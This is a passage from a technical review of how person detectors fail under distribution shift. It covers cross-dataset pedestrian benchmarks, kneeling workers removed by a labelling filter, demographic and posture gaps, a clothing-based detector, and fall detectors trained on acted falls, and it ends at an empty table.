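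The broad collections helped most on Caltech. After training on CrowdHuman alone, Cascade R-CNN had an error of 3.4% there, nearly half its error after training on Caltech. It found many more of the mostly hidden people (an error of 32.3%, down from 55.3%) but fewer of the small ones (11.2%, up from 7.4%), perhaps because web photographs seldom centre on someone 80 metres away. On CityPersons and EuroCity Persons, the same training gave errors of 15.1% and 17.9%, much higher than those of detectors trained on those datasets.

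None of these comparisons can separate the effect of variety from that of density or quantity, because CrowdHuman has more of all three than any driving dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that error on CityPersons kept falling as they added more CityPersons images, so quantity alone has some effect. They also found that error on Caltech rose from 26.9% to 37.5% when they trained on boxes around only the visible part of each person instead of boxes aligned to the whole body, so a change in how annotators draw boxes can be mistaken for a failure to generalise.

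Later work suggests that varied training data alone may not solve the problem. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) tested a standard detector on every pairing of several general and specialised datasets. Performance dropped most when the detector was trained on the diverse, general datasets and tested on a specialised one, even after the researchers accounted for mismatched labels. A large training set doesn't guarantee good performance on other datasets either. In *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces an infrared and colour dataset for driving, models trained on LLVIP did poorly on the other datasets, although LLVIP is far larger than most of them.

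### Broad images first, driving images second

Broad data can lack distant pedestrians, and driving data can lack variety, so one approach is to use both. Hasan and colleagues trained a detector first on a broad collection and then on EuroCity Persons, which is more similar to the test images. They call this progressive training. The detector saw no training images from the dataset used for testing.

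| Training of Cascade R-CNN | CityPersons test | Caltech test |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training images | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| EuroCity Persons | 10.9% | 8.1% |
| CrowdHuman | 15.1% | 3.4% |
| Wider Pedestrian | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 10.3% | 2.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7% | 2.5% |

The best training sequence beat training on the target dataset by 1.5 points on CityPersons and 3.7 on Caltech. The order seems to matter, because pooling CrowdHuman, Wider Pedestrian and EuroCity Persons into one training set gave 10.9% on CityPersons, no better than EuroCity Persons alone. On Caltech, the broad images produced almost all of the gain, and the second stage added less than a point.

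A detector built on MobileNet, a backbone light enough for drones and cars, gained more. Its miss rate on CityPersons was 19.1% after training on EuroCity Persons alone and 11.4% when training started with Wider Pedestrian. But the method did little for mostly hidden people. The full-sized detector's miss rate for them on CityPersons was 37.7% after the best sequence and 37.0% after ordinary training on CityPersons.

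The follow-up study, *Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2022), includes a clear exception. CSP's error on Caltech was 4.8% after training on CrowdHuman, but rose to 11.0% after further training on EuroCity Persons. Box shapes may again be the problem, since CSP's design could not match the boxes in that second stage well. Progressive training works well for Cascade R-CNN, but a developer using another detector would have to check that each stage helps.

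### Transformers

The same follow-up compared HRNet, a convolutional network built from sliding filters, with Swin, a transformer, as backbones for Cascade R-CNN. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to weigh how relevant other parts of an image are to each part.

Swin beat HRNet when the shift was small. It scored 4.5% against HRNet's 6.9% (lower is better) when both were trained and tested on EuroCity Persons, and 14.8% against 17.4% when they were trained on CityPersons and tested on EuroCity Persons. After training on CrowdHuman, Swin did worse on Caltech, scoring 10.1% against HRNet's 3.4%. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks cope better with large shifts, although in their own tests Swin trained on Wider Pedestrian beat HRNet on CityPersons, 13.9% to 16.0%. They also conceded that engineers had spent nearly a decade tuning convolutional networks and had only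 begun with transformers.

More recent work has weakened this conclusion as a general rule. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) cites a transformer-based detector, RC-DETR, as the state of the art on CrowdHuman, with a log-average miss rate of 38.9%. That result shows that crowds remain hard even for detectors trained on them, but because RC-DETR was trained and tested on the same dataset, it does not establish which kind of network generalises better.

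The 2022 study also called the "reasonable" subset of Caltech "almost solved". After a final round of training on Caltech itself, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 1.7% on that subset, compared with 0.88% for a human. The same detector's miss rate was 25.7% for people who were mostly hidden.

### Cross-dataset results in 2025 and 2026

Detectors trained on a narrow dataset still lose much of their accuracy on another dataset. Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, trained YOLOv7 on pedestrians in KITTI and tested it on BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. Its average precision was 11.1%, 56.2 percentage points below the in-domain result. They started from random weights so that only the dataset would affect the outcome. Few developers would start from random weights today, so the result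 shows how much KITTI lacks rather than how a commercial detector would perform.

Most developers now start from a model already trained on a very large image collection. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector with a frozen backbone of seven billion weights, to which the researchers added and trained only 100 million more. Its average precision was about 66% both on ordinary COCO photographs and on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in sketches, paintings, bad weather and other unusual styles. In 2020, it would have been very surprising if a detector had scored equally well on both. However, COCO-O is not a pedestrian benchmark, and a backbone of that size is hard to run in a car.

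Open-vocabulary detectors need no training on the task. The user types a word, and the model looks for matching objects. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) tested one, Grounding DINO, on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to the street images used in CityPersons. Averaged over eight classes, Grounding DINO scored 34.3%, compared with 29.6% for an older type of detector trained on the clear images. For people, it scored 33.4%, compared with 38.9% for the older detector and 48.3% for a detector that had adapted to the foggy images.

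Part of that deficit may come from the labels. Cityscapes labels people on foot and riders separately, and *VLOD-TTA* (2025) found that an open-vocabulary detector often boxed a cyclist correctly but labelled the cyclist a person. The benchmark counts this as an error, although the detection would be good enough for a braking system. The same paper found that larger input images improved the results substantially, so a poor score may also reflect the test settings.

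The wording of a text prompt can affect what a model detects as a person. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, applied the model SAM3 to nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, without training it on any of the images. The prompt "person" also picked up people on billboards, so they used "pedestrian" instead. Across all ten classes, SAM3 found and correctly named 84% of the objects in range. Lowering its score threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 roughly doubled the number of boxes and improved precision for pedestrians more than for any other class they mention, because the model tends to give small objects low scores. It is an open question whether "pedestrian" is a good prompt for detecting a worker kneeling beside a trench.

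In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), the best open-vocabulary detector found only 24.7% of the objects in aerial images. Additional training on the task may help. *WHU-Infra3D* (2026) held out one city at a time and found that open-vocabulary detectors with such training lost less performance in the new city than conventional detectors did. Both studies tested detection of general objects or roadside equipment, so they provide little evidence about detecting people.

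Nobody seems to have rerun the 2020 comparison with current detectors on the same three datasets, and the newer results use different measures. The gap seems to have nearly closed where the training data are broad and include images similar to those in use, as it already had for Cascade R-CNN in 2020. It remains wide for narrow training data and unfamiliar viewpoints. Large pre-trained models have mostly made that breadth easier to obtain. Developers still need images from the place where the detector will work, and labels on some of them to measure its miss rate.

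### Whether the models have already seen the test images

Web-scale training data may include the test images themselves, which was rarely a concern when detectors were trained on Caltech or CityPersons. Images from well-known driving datasets appear in papers, tutorials and code repositories, so a collection of hundreds of millions of downloaded pictures will probably contain some of them. A model trained on a test image, even without its boxes, may do better on that image than on one of a new street.

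There is little evidence on whether open-vocabulary detectors were trained on images from the driving benchmarks used to test them. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) lists Objects365, GQA, Flickr30k and CC3M as the training collections for YOLO-World, one such detector. None is a driving benchmark, but the names alone don't show whether the collections contain copies of benchmark images. No one appears to have published a search for CityPersons, EuroCity Persons or nuScenes images in these models' training data, so their results on such datasets may be somewhat inflated.

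One remedy is to keep the test images secret. For a track of the 2026 AI City Challenge, the organisers hid the training and test images, which came from traffic cameras and showed vehicles and people. Entrants submitted software that trained and ran without their seeing the images, and the test included a city absent from the training data. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* describes the winning entry, by Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), which scored a mean average precision of 47.53%, 24.29 points above the baseline. Using a version of progressive training, they taught a transformer to find objects of any kind in 40,000 images from other traffic datasets before training it on the hidden training images. They also tried removing colour from every image so that the model could not rely on one city's lighting or cameras, but this version scored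 slightly lower, at 46.63%.

The test set was hidden, but entrants could still see their scores on it. Pham and colleagues used scores on the full set to compare image resolutions, and scores on half of it to choose their pre-training data. They therefore tuned their final settings to that test to some extent, which is a milder form of what Hasan and colleagues had criticised six years earlier.

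## Kneeling workers and other postures that detectors miss

The CityPersons benchmark does not score detectors on sitting people or unusual postures. This matters little for a detector that only has to find people walking along a street, but on the solar building sites where Gritt Robotics runs its robots, crews kneel at motors and work underneath the panels. Kneeling, squatting and deeply bent workers were scarce in the firm's training data. Evidence from Agarwal and colleagues suggests that the software that prepares the data discards many examples of them, and that these workers are also harder to detect.

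### How a labelling pipeline loses people

Marking every joint by hand in months of site video would be expensive, so the firm uses an automatic pipeline. A detector draws boxes around people, and a model called Neural Localizer Fields estimates where each person's joints are and how uncertain each estimate is. The pipeline keeps a person only if the detector's confidence score is at least 0.5 and the average joint uncertainty is at most 150 millimetres. It then drops near-identical poses from neighbouring frames and sorts the rest into 14 groups.

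The detector proposed about 7,000 people, and 3,762 remained at the end. Only 84 of them (2.23%) were in the two low-pose groups, with 41 kneeling or squatting and 43 bent double.

The filter has a sensible purpose, since badly placed joints would spoil a dataset about posture. However, a worker who kneels behind a pile of material may have hopeless joint estimates and a perfectly good box, and a person detector needs only the box. The 2.23% therefore mixes how often workers kneel in the footage with how often kneeling workers get through the filter. If s is the share of low poses before filtering, s′ the share afterwards, and k the pass rate of low poses divided by that of all other poses, then

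s′ / (1 − s′) = k × s / (1 − s).

At k = 1 the filter leaves the share alone, and at k = 0.5 it roughly halves a small share.

### Measuring what the filter threw away

Agarwal and colleagues first estimated k by assigning each rejected person to the nearest pose group, which gave 0.32. They did not trust this estimate because the joints of rejected people are mostly uncertain, and a few misplaced joints can make a standing person look folded up. To test this, they added similar errors to the joints of people who had passed the filter, and the pipeline labelled a similar share of those people as low poses. Noise alone could therefore have produced the result, so they excluded it from their evidence and tried four other ways of recognising a low pose.

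| Check | What it uses | Pass rate relative to other poses |
|---|---|---|
| Box shape | Width of the box divided by its height | 0.26 |
| Vertical body span | How far the estimated skeleton extends vertically | 0.43–0.47 |
| Image appearance | A classifier that looks at the cropped photograph | 0.50 |
| Scene-based alignment | Estimated joints, with "up" taken from the surroundings | 0.66 |

All four values are well below 1, but each check has a weakness. Box shape can make a standing worker whose legs are hidden look like a low pose, because that worker also has a wide box. The classifier did well on recordings it had not seen, but nobody has checked its answers on rejected people. The other two checks still rely partly on the doubtful joints. Because these weaknesses differ, the agreement between the checks is decent evidence that the filter removes low poses more often than other poses,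 but it does not establish how much more often. By the formula above, a share of 2.23% after filtering would correspond to 3.3% before it if k is 0.66, and to 8.1% if k is 0.26. Even this range is rough, because each check defines low poses differently and removing near-identical poses also changed the counts.

Most of the unequal filtering seems to come from the limit on joint uncertainty. Relaxing that limit narrowed the gap, while changing the required confidence score had much less effect.

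To correct for tilted cameras, the pipeline also assumed that the direction from a person's ankles to their pelvis is up. This is reasonable for someone standing, but it works poorly for kneeling workers because their ankles are behind them. In frames with low poses, this direction was sometimes nearly opposite to an estimate based on the surrounding scene. A wrong "up" can rotate a body into the wrong pose group, so the pipeline may have mislabelled some of the kneeling workers it did keep.

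None of these checks includes workers the detector never drew a box around. A firm that trains its next detector on the output of its current one would therefore lose some kneeling workers from the training data before the filter ran.

### The same figures standing and kneeling

Photographs of kneeling and standing workers usually differ in other ways besides posture, such as the lighting or what is in front of the person. To isolate posture, Agarwal and colleagues rendered versions of 200 construction scenes by computer, keeping the cameras, lighting, surroundings and positions of the people fixed. They compared 968 people across these versions, using the YOLO model they had fine-tuned on 200 public construction images.

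Replacing the original digital figures with new ones, still standing, raised recall by about 17 percentage points, to 54.6%. Putting the new figures into low poses then lowered it by about 17 points (95% interval 14.4 to 20.3). Changing the figures therefore affected recall about as much as changing their posture, so recall on rendered people depends heavily on which digital models are used. The posture comparison avoids this problem by using the same figures for standing and low poses.

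A crouching figure is also shorter in the image, and small people are harder to detect in any posture. The researchers therefore added two versions of the scenes, one with standing figures shrunk to crouching height and one with crouching figures enlarged to standing height. They resized in both directions because shrinking a figure uncovers some of what is behind it, while enlarging it hides more. They limited this comparison to 130 people in 79 scenes who were clear of the image edges and did not overlap others much.

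| Comparison on the 130 people | Drop in recall for low poses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original sizes | 29.2 points | 20.8 to 38.1 |
| Standing figures shrunk | 17.7 points | 10.2 to 25.6 |
| Crouching figures enlarged | 24.6 points | 16.4 to 33.3 |

Box height thus accounts for between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap. In two of the paper's example photographs, a kneeling worker's box is 0.60 times as wide as it is tall, and a standing worker's is 0.37 times. A standing figure shrunk to a kneeling worker's height would therefore have a box with only about 60% of the area, yet the detector still found more of the shrunken standing figures than of the kneeling workers. The rest of the gap may come from the unfamiliar outline of a kneeling person, or from legs and arms that hide other parts of the body. The experiment cannot separate these two causes, because kneeling changes both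 at once.

The result needs independent confirmation because it comes from a preprint by a company studying its own pipeline, and it concerns simulated people and a detector with very little construction training. Agarwal and colleagues also tested OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, with the prompts "person" and "worker". Over all 968 people, its recall fell by 14.7 points when the figures changed posture, and by 10.0 points with heights matched. On the subset of 130, however, the intervals for these differences included zero, so the differences there could be due to chance. They have not yet repeated the comparison on real photographs.

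### Legs, elbows and the direction a person faces

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied far more people, in real photographs of European streets, but compared much milder postures. Annotators had already marked 17 joints on each pedestrian, so a program could sort people by posture. It counted legs as "aligned" if both knees were bent by no more than 12 degrees and the legs were close together. It counted elbows as bent if at least one arm was bent by 90 degrees or more.

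The researchers measured the gap between two groups with the equal opportunity difference:

EOD = miss rate of the smaller group − miss rate of the larger group.

The idea behind the name is that everyone who is really there should have the same chance of being found. A positive value means that the detector misses the smaller group more often. False alarms play no part, because a box with nobody in it has no posture. These are the averages over eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25:

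| Smaller group (share of people) | Larger group (share of people) | EOD |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned legs (38.9%) | Legs apart or bent (61.1%) | +6.8 points |
| Bent elbow (25.3%) | Straight elbows (74.7%) | −4.9 points |
| Seen from the side (31.3%) | Seen from the front (38.6%) | +3.0 points |
| Seen from behind (30.1%) | Seen from the side (31.3%) | −6.3 points |
| Seen from behind (30.1%) | Seen from the front (38.6%) | −3.3 points |

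Rarity does not fully explain which people detectors miss, as the elbow row shows most clearly. Straight elbows are three times as common as bent ones, yet detectors miss people with straight elbows more often. People seen from behind are also the smallest of the three orientation groups and the easiest to detect.

These are shares of the test images, and the detectors had trained on other datasets. The detectors trained on CityPersons, which shows ordinary streets much like those in the test, had the same gap as those trained on COCO, where bent elbows may well be more common because many people are holding something. The gap more likely arises because some shapes are easier to tell from the background. A bent arm gives a distinctive outline, whereas someone with straight arms and legs together resembles a post. This would also explain why people standing still are harder to find than people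 in mid-stride, though the study doesn't test it.

Collecting more examples of a posture does not necessarily bring its miss rate down to the average, so developers have to measure the miss rate for each posture instead of guessing it from the number of examples.

With so many pedestrians, even trivial gaps are statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also computed Cohen's h, an effect size that does not grow with the number of people. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ it is

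h = 2 arcsin √m₁ − 2 arcsin √m₂,

and the usual convention treats 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. The average was 0.16 for legs and 0.12 for elbows, so these are small effects. For the side view, even a small effect matters, because people seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car.

Hidden joints had a larger effect, about 0.55 for an ankle or knee. The effect was much smaller for parts of the head, such as the nose (0.11), partly because a joint counts as hidden even if the person's own body covers it. Everyone who faces away therefore has a hidden nose, and people seen from behind are easy to detect. A hidden ankle more often means that a car or another person is in the way.

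These gaps varied a lot between detectors. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN and by 32.9 points for YOLOv12-X. Box size explains little of the gaps. Among people more than 110 pixels tall, every gap kept the same sign, and the average gaps for legs, elbows and orientation changed by less than 1.5 points.

These findings are consistent with the result for kneeling workers, even though bent legs seem to help in one study and hurt in the other. A 12-degree knee bend is part of a stride, and the program grouped kneeling people with people walking. The street images contain so many walkers that kneeling people would hardly affect the group's average. Grouping a rare, difficult posture with a common, easy one can therefore hide the difficulty.

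### Children, women and skin tone

Researchers compared how well detectors found pedestrians of different ages, sexes and skin tones for several years before they looked at posture. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) added age and sex labels to the INRIA Person Dataset and tested the 24 best methods from the Caltech benchmark. All 24 missed children more often than adults. The average difference between the sexes was not statistically significant.

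*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later revised as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports a larger audit of eight newer detectors, four for general objects and four built for pedestrians. Two annotators judged the age and sex of people in 8,311 street images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, and a third person settled disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them.

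| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 points |
| YOLOX (general) | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 points |
| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points |
| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 points |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 points |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. This problem would be hard to see in an overall score because children were only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label. Leaving them out would lower the average miss rate only from about 24.3% to 23.8%.

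The table also shows a weakness of measuring fairness by the difference in miss rates. CSP misses almost twice as many children as Cascade R-CNN, but it looks fairer by that measure because it also misses more than a third of adults. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with lower miss rates generally had smaller gaps between postures. For age, the pattern is closer to the reverse. A developer who wants to protect children should look at the miss rate for children first.

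The detection gap between children and adults is better established than its cause. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because their boxes are smaller, and they show that children and undetected people both tend to have small boxes. But they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were equally tall, as the construction study did for kneeling figures. The gap remained when they repeated the test with only 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, so it does not depend on the mix of children and adults in the test. Because the detectors stayed the same, this test can't show whether they would have done better with more children in their training images.

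Darkness made everyone harder to detect. The average miss rate for children rose from 41.3% by day to 63.2% at night, and for adults from 18.8% to 37.7%. The gap between children and adults grew by three points, but the reported percentages imply that only 71 children appeared in the night images, too few to establish such a small change. There is better evidence that darkness widened the gap between women and men. The average difference was only 0.1 points by day, but at night detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. Rain also raised miss rates but hardly changed the gaps between groups.

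The studies disagree about skin tone. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) labelled pedestrians in BDD100K using dermatologists' six-type Fitzpatrick scale. They found a disparity between types 1 to 3 and the darker types 4 to 6 that neither time of day nor occlusion explained. *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a King's College London press release about the work of Li and colleagues, reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. The release attributed this to training images in which darker-skinned people were too rare.

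The revised paper no longer reports that 7.5% gap. On average, the detectors instead missed light-skinned people slightly more often, by 0.44 points, but this difference is not significant. Three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, and none of the pedestrian detectors had a significant difference.

Skin tone may still matter. All the skin-tone results in the audit come from BDD100K, with 789 darker-skinned people. In a sample of that size, if a detector misses 30% of people, a difference of less than about 3.6 points would not be statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also tested different detectors from those in the audit. The evidence on skin tone is mixed and depends on the detector, unlike the strong and consistent evidence that detectors miss children.

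### Keeping the boxes and adding the right images

The easiest remedy for the construction pipeline is to filter detector data and posture data separately. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping a person for detector training whenever the box is valid, even if the joint estimates are poor, and applying the strict filter only to posture data. Someone would still have to check the boxes, since some are false alarms or badly placed. The researchers have not yet trained a detector on data kept this way, so the benefit is unmeasured. Separate filtering also cannot recover workers whom the first detector never boxed.

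They also recommend checking a sample of both the accepted and the rejected people by hand, and stating which pipeline stage any reported share refers to. If the firm had reported only that 2.23% of its examples were low poses, a reader might have concluded that workers rarely kneel.

Collecting more footage of the same kind is an inefficient way to get more examples of low poses. Only 0.95% of the people in the firm's own retained images are in low poses, so finding 1,000 examples would require about 105,000 retained people. At the 10.5% share found in the outside construction dataset, it would take about 9,500 people. It therefore makes sense to choose footage of tasks that involve kneeling, or to ask workers to kneel in different places and light. Rendered workers could supply further examples, but whether they improve detection on a real site is untested.

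Additional training can help some groups and hurt others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv12-S on CityPersons and compared it with the original. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap for legs shrank from 12.6 to 6.8 points and the gap for elbows from 7.7 to 4.3. But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5, which a developer who checked only the legs would have missed.

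Li and colleagues propose brightening images and raising their contrast before detection, because the gaps were smallest in the images with the highest contrast. However, they compared different photographs and did not test whether editing an image helps. Brightening a dark image also can't restore detail that the camera failed to record.

### Looking for clothes instead of bodies

Ono's HitoMi-Cam detects people by the material of their clothing, regardless of posture. The camera has four lenses, each with a filter for a narrow band of light, three in the visible range and one at its far red edge. Cotton, polyester and wool reflect these bands in characteristic proportions. A very small neural network uses a pixel's four brightness values to classify it as clothing or not, and the software then draws a box around each connected patch of clothing pixels. Because the network classifies each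 pixel separately, the wearer can be standing or curled up without affecting the result.

The method is also fast. It processes 23 images a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer on which the largest YOLOv5 model needs 2.7 seconds per image. Ono compared average precision in three settings:

| Detector | Ordinary scenes | Simulated rescue | One person in extreme postures |
|---|---|---|---|
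| HitoMi-Cam | 34.0% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 86.4% | 50.6% | 76.2% |
| YOLOv5s | 93.6% | 52.0% | 93.0% |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 97.8% | 53.6% | 97.6% |

The rescue result is weaker evidence than it looks because the scene contained no people. Ono laid clothes on the ground in odd shapes, some wet, among plants and blue tarpaulins, so a detector that reports no person there is arguably right. The scene with extreme postures is a better test because it shows a real person, Ono himself. In that scene, the largest YOLO model did slightly better than HitoMi-Cam and the smallest did much worse, so HitoMi-Cam's main advantage may be on devices too weak to run a large detector.

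Other choices in the evaluation also favoured HitoMi-Cam. Its boxes cover only clothes, so Ono counted a detection as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5. In the scene with extreme postures, the number of correct detections dropped sharply once the required overlap exceeded 0.3. He also reported the best-suited of 42 training runs. In ordinary scenes, the system often boxed only a shirt or merged several people into one box, which may be tolerable for a rescue team but not for a robot that has to steer between workers.

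HitoMi-Cam needs daylight or similar light, and an operator has to photograph a white plate before each scene to correct for the colour of the light. Ono has not verified that it works at night. Mud changes how clothes reflect light. The system also cannot distinguish a jacket on a hook from a jacket on a worker. Ono suggests ignoring targets that don't move, but this would also discard an injured person lying still.

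The way engineers combine HitoMi-Cam with an ordinary detector greatly affects how many kneeling workers they find. Ono proposes that HitoMi-Cam pick out regions that look like clothing and that the ordinary detector then examine only those regions. This reduces computing time, but both systems would have to detect a kneeling worker. If each found 80% of kneeling workers and their errors were independent, this arrangement would find 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A robot that stopped when either system detected a person would find 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, but it would also stop for the false alarms of both.

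## Fall detectors trained on acted falls

A fall detector alerts a carer when it detects someone falling or on the floor because of a fall. Like the kneeling workers on the solar building sites, such people are scarce in most image collections. Developers have mostly filled the gap with images of actors, which creates its own distribution shift.

### Why care homes want automatic detection

Lying on the floor for hours after a fall (a "long lie") can do more harm than the fall itself. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which half of the older people who had a long lie died within six months, even if the fall had not directly injured them. Some of those deaths were probably due to the frailty that kept people from getting up, but faster help could still reduce dehydration, hypothermia and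 pressure sores. An alarm button doesn't always bring that help, because a person may be unconscious or unable to reach it, and some people don't press it even when they can.

Staff also miss many falls. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues compared staff records with continuous video in a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions (*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, 2026). The video showed 74 falls, but staff had recorded only 21 of them, perhaps because some residents were up again before anyone arrived.

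### Why the data come from actors

Bagalà and colleagues estimated that recording 100 real falls with body-worn sensors would take about 100,000 days of measurement. According to *Robots in Nursing Homes*, 66% to 75% of nursing home falls happen in the resident's own room, so recording them with cameras raises a privacy problem.

Researchers collected years of video from two care homes near Vancouver, but only in shared spaces such as lounges and corridors. *Development and validation of a questionnaire for analyzing real-life falls* reports that in 2010, 45% of falls in the home with 216 cameras happened in shared spaces, and the cameras caught 65% of those, or 29% of all falls there. The 48 cameras in the other home caught less than 10% of its falls that year. *Elderly Fall Detection Systems*, a survey, mentions two groups that recorded far fewer real falls. One captured nine in several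 years, and the other hired stunt actors and compiled a dataset of 454 falls, of which nine were real.

### How acted falls differ from real ones

Frail older people cannot safely be asked to fall on purpose. *An Unobtrusive Fall Detection and Alerting System* used no volunteers over 45 and gave them a spongy cushion to land on. The Vancouver care residents in Komisar, Dojnov and colleagues (2022), *Injuries from falls by older adults in long-term care captured on video*, had a mean age of 84. They hit the floor or an object with a hand or wrist in 71% of falls, and with the head in 35%.

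Actors usually fall in a controlled space, whereas residents fall among furniture. *Interactions during falls with environmental objects* (Shishov, Komisar and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,759 of the Vancouver falls that began from standing height. In 60% of them, the resident touched something other than the floor on the way down, most often by grabbing an object or bracing a hand against it. The study excluded another 1,199 falls, 40% of all those on video, because they began lower down, for example from a chair. Camera footage may therefore show someone sliding off a seat behind a table, who is not upright when the fall begins.

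An actor also knows the fall is coming. *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction* (2025) warns that acted falls contain "intent-to-fall" cues. A model that learned those cues would be relying on signals that accidental falls lack. Real fallers try to save themselves. *On the Heterogeneity of Existing Repositories of Movements* describes a comparison in which four older people who fell backwards made jerkier movements than 18 young volunteers imitating them. In the real falls that Bagalà and colleagues studied, the body often moved more slowly before impact than algorithms designed around acted falls required.

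Most acted datasets use fixed cameras with a clear side view of the room, whereas a care home may mount its camera on the ceiling. Actors also tend to stand up right after falling, so the videos contain little of the "long lie", when a person remains on the floor unable to get up, which a care home most needs to detect.

### Thirteen algorithms on real falls

Researchers tested fall detectors developed on acted falls against real ones using body-worn sensors years before they did so systematically using video. Bagalà and colleagues ran thirteen published algorithms on recordings of 29 real falls from accelerometers worn on the lower back. The study shows how acted falls can mislead developers, but because it didn't use cameras, it gives no miss rate for a vision model.

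Most of the algorithms were short lists of rules. A typical one required an impact above a set strength, followed by a body position close to horizontal. Some also required a moment of free fall or a minimum speed. The original developers had mostly set these limits using healthy volunteers, and in one case two martial arts students.

Nearly all the real falls came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's and causes frequent falls. The researchers measured sensitivity, the medical term for recall, and specificity, the share of fall-free periods in which the algorithm raised no alarm. They calculated specificity from 1,170 one-minute periods in which the patient was moving, because no algorithm would mistake a sleeping patient for a falling one.

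| Algorithm | Sensitivity claimed | Sensitivity on real falls | Specificity claimed | Specificity in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourke3 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 97% |
| Kangas (eight versions) | 76–97% | below 55% | 100% | above 94% |
| Chen | none | 76% | none | 94% |
| Average of all thirteen | – | 57% | – | 83% |

The average sensitivity of 57% is inflated by two algorithms whose thresholds the researchers had fitted on these same 29 falls to catch every one. Without them, the average is about 49%. Those two algorithms also raised an alarm in more than 80% of the active minutes without a fall, and up to 85 times a day for one patient.

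Algorithms with more conditions missed more real falls, because a fall had to meet every condition to be detected. Many patients landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table or walking frame, and never reached the horizontal position that the conditions required.

More realistic acting can help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* trained a machine-learning model on falls in which volunteers imitated the most common circumstances of real falls. The model detected eight of ten real falls, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour. Ten falls are too few to show that it beats Bourke3, since its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 44% and 97%.

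### OmniFall: from staged video to real accidents

In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) built a similar test for video. They combined eight public datasets of acted falls, which show 101 people in about 14 hours of footage, not counting parallel views from extra cameras. For real falls, they selected 818 web videos of accidents, totalling 2.65 hours, and reserved 70% for testing. These videos over-represent spectacular accidents, such as falls from heights or during sport, and none come from care homes. The researchers used them because they considered it ethically impractical to collect footage of elderly people's real falls.

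Annotators gave every frame one of 16 labels. "Fall" means the uncontrolled descent, "fallen" means being on the ground afterwards, and "lying" means having lain down on purpose. A system that recognises the fallen state can still raise an alarm if it missed the fall.

The researchers then trained a video model, VideoMAE, separately on seven of the acted datasets. (The eighth has only one actor.) They tested each version on new people from the same dataset and on the web accidents. The table gives the share of clips the model recognised:

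| Training data | Falls, same dataset | Falls, web accidents | Fallen, same dataset | Fallen, web accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMDFall | 91.2% | 51.1% | 92.0% | 10.0% |
| UP-Fall | 57.9% | 9.5% | 40.4% | 1.6% |
| Le2i | 100% | 56.8% | 100% | 50.5% |
| GMDCSA24 | 76.5% | 37.8% | 76.5% | 12.3% |
| EDF | 100% | 15.6% | 65.0% | 18.9% |
| OCCU | 100% | 8.7% | 100% | 1.5% |
| CaucaFall | 100% | 8.0% | 100% | 11.2% |

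Some of the perfect scores come from very small tests, since the EDF and OCCU test sets each include only one person. Even so, recall fell by at least 38 percentage points for every dataset.

Acting cannot explain the whole drop. The model trained on CMDFall, the largest acted dataset, detected 51% of the falls in the web accidents but only 12% of those in UP-Fall and 6% of those in EDF, which are also acted. A new room and a new camera can evidently reduce detection as much as the change from acted to real falls. The web videos also include outdoor scenes and moving cameras, so isolating the effect of acting would require acted and real falls from the same rooms and cameras.

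### Whether synthetic video helps

Schneider and colleagues also generated 12,000 five-second clips with the video model Wan 2.2. They varied the age, build, clothing and surroundings of the people and included scenes of people who stay on the ground. The model tended to make people smile as they fell, so the researchers had to specify startled or panicked faces.

They compared training sets by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). These are the results on the web accidents:

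| Model and training data | F1 for falls | F1 for fallen |
|---|---|---|
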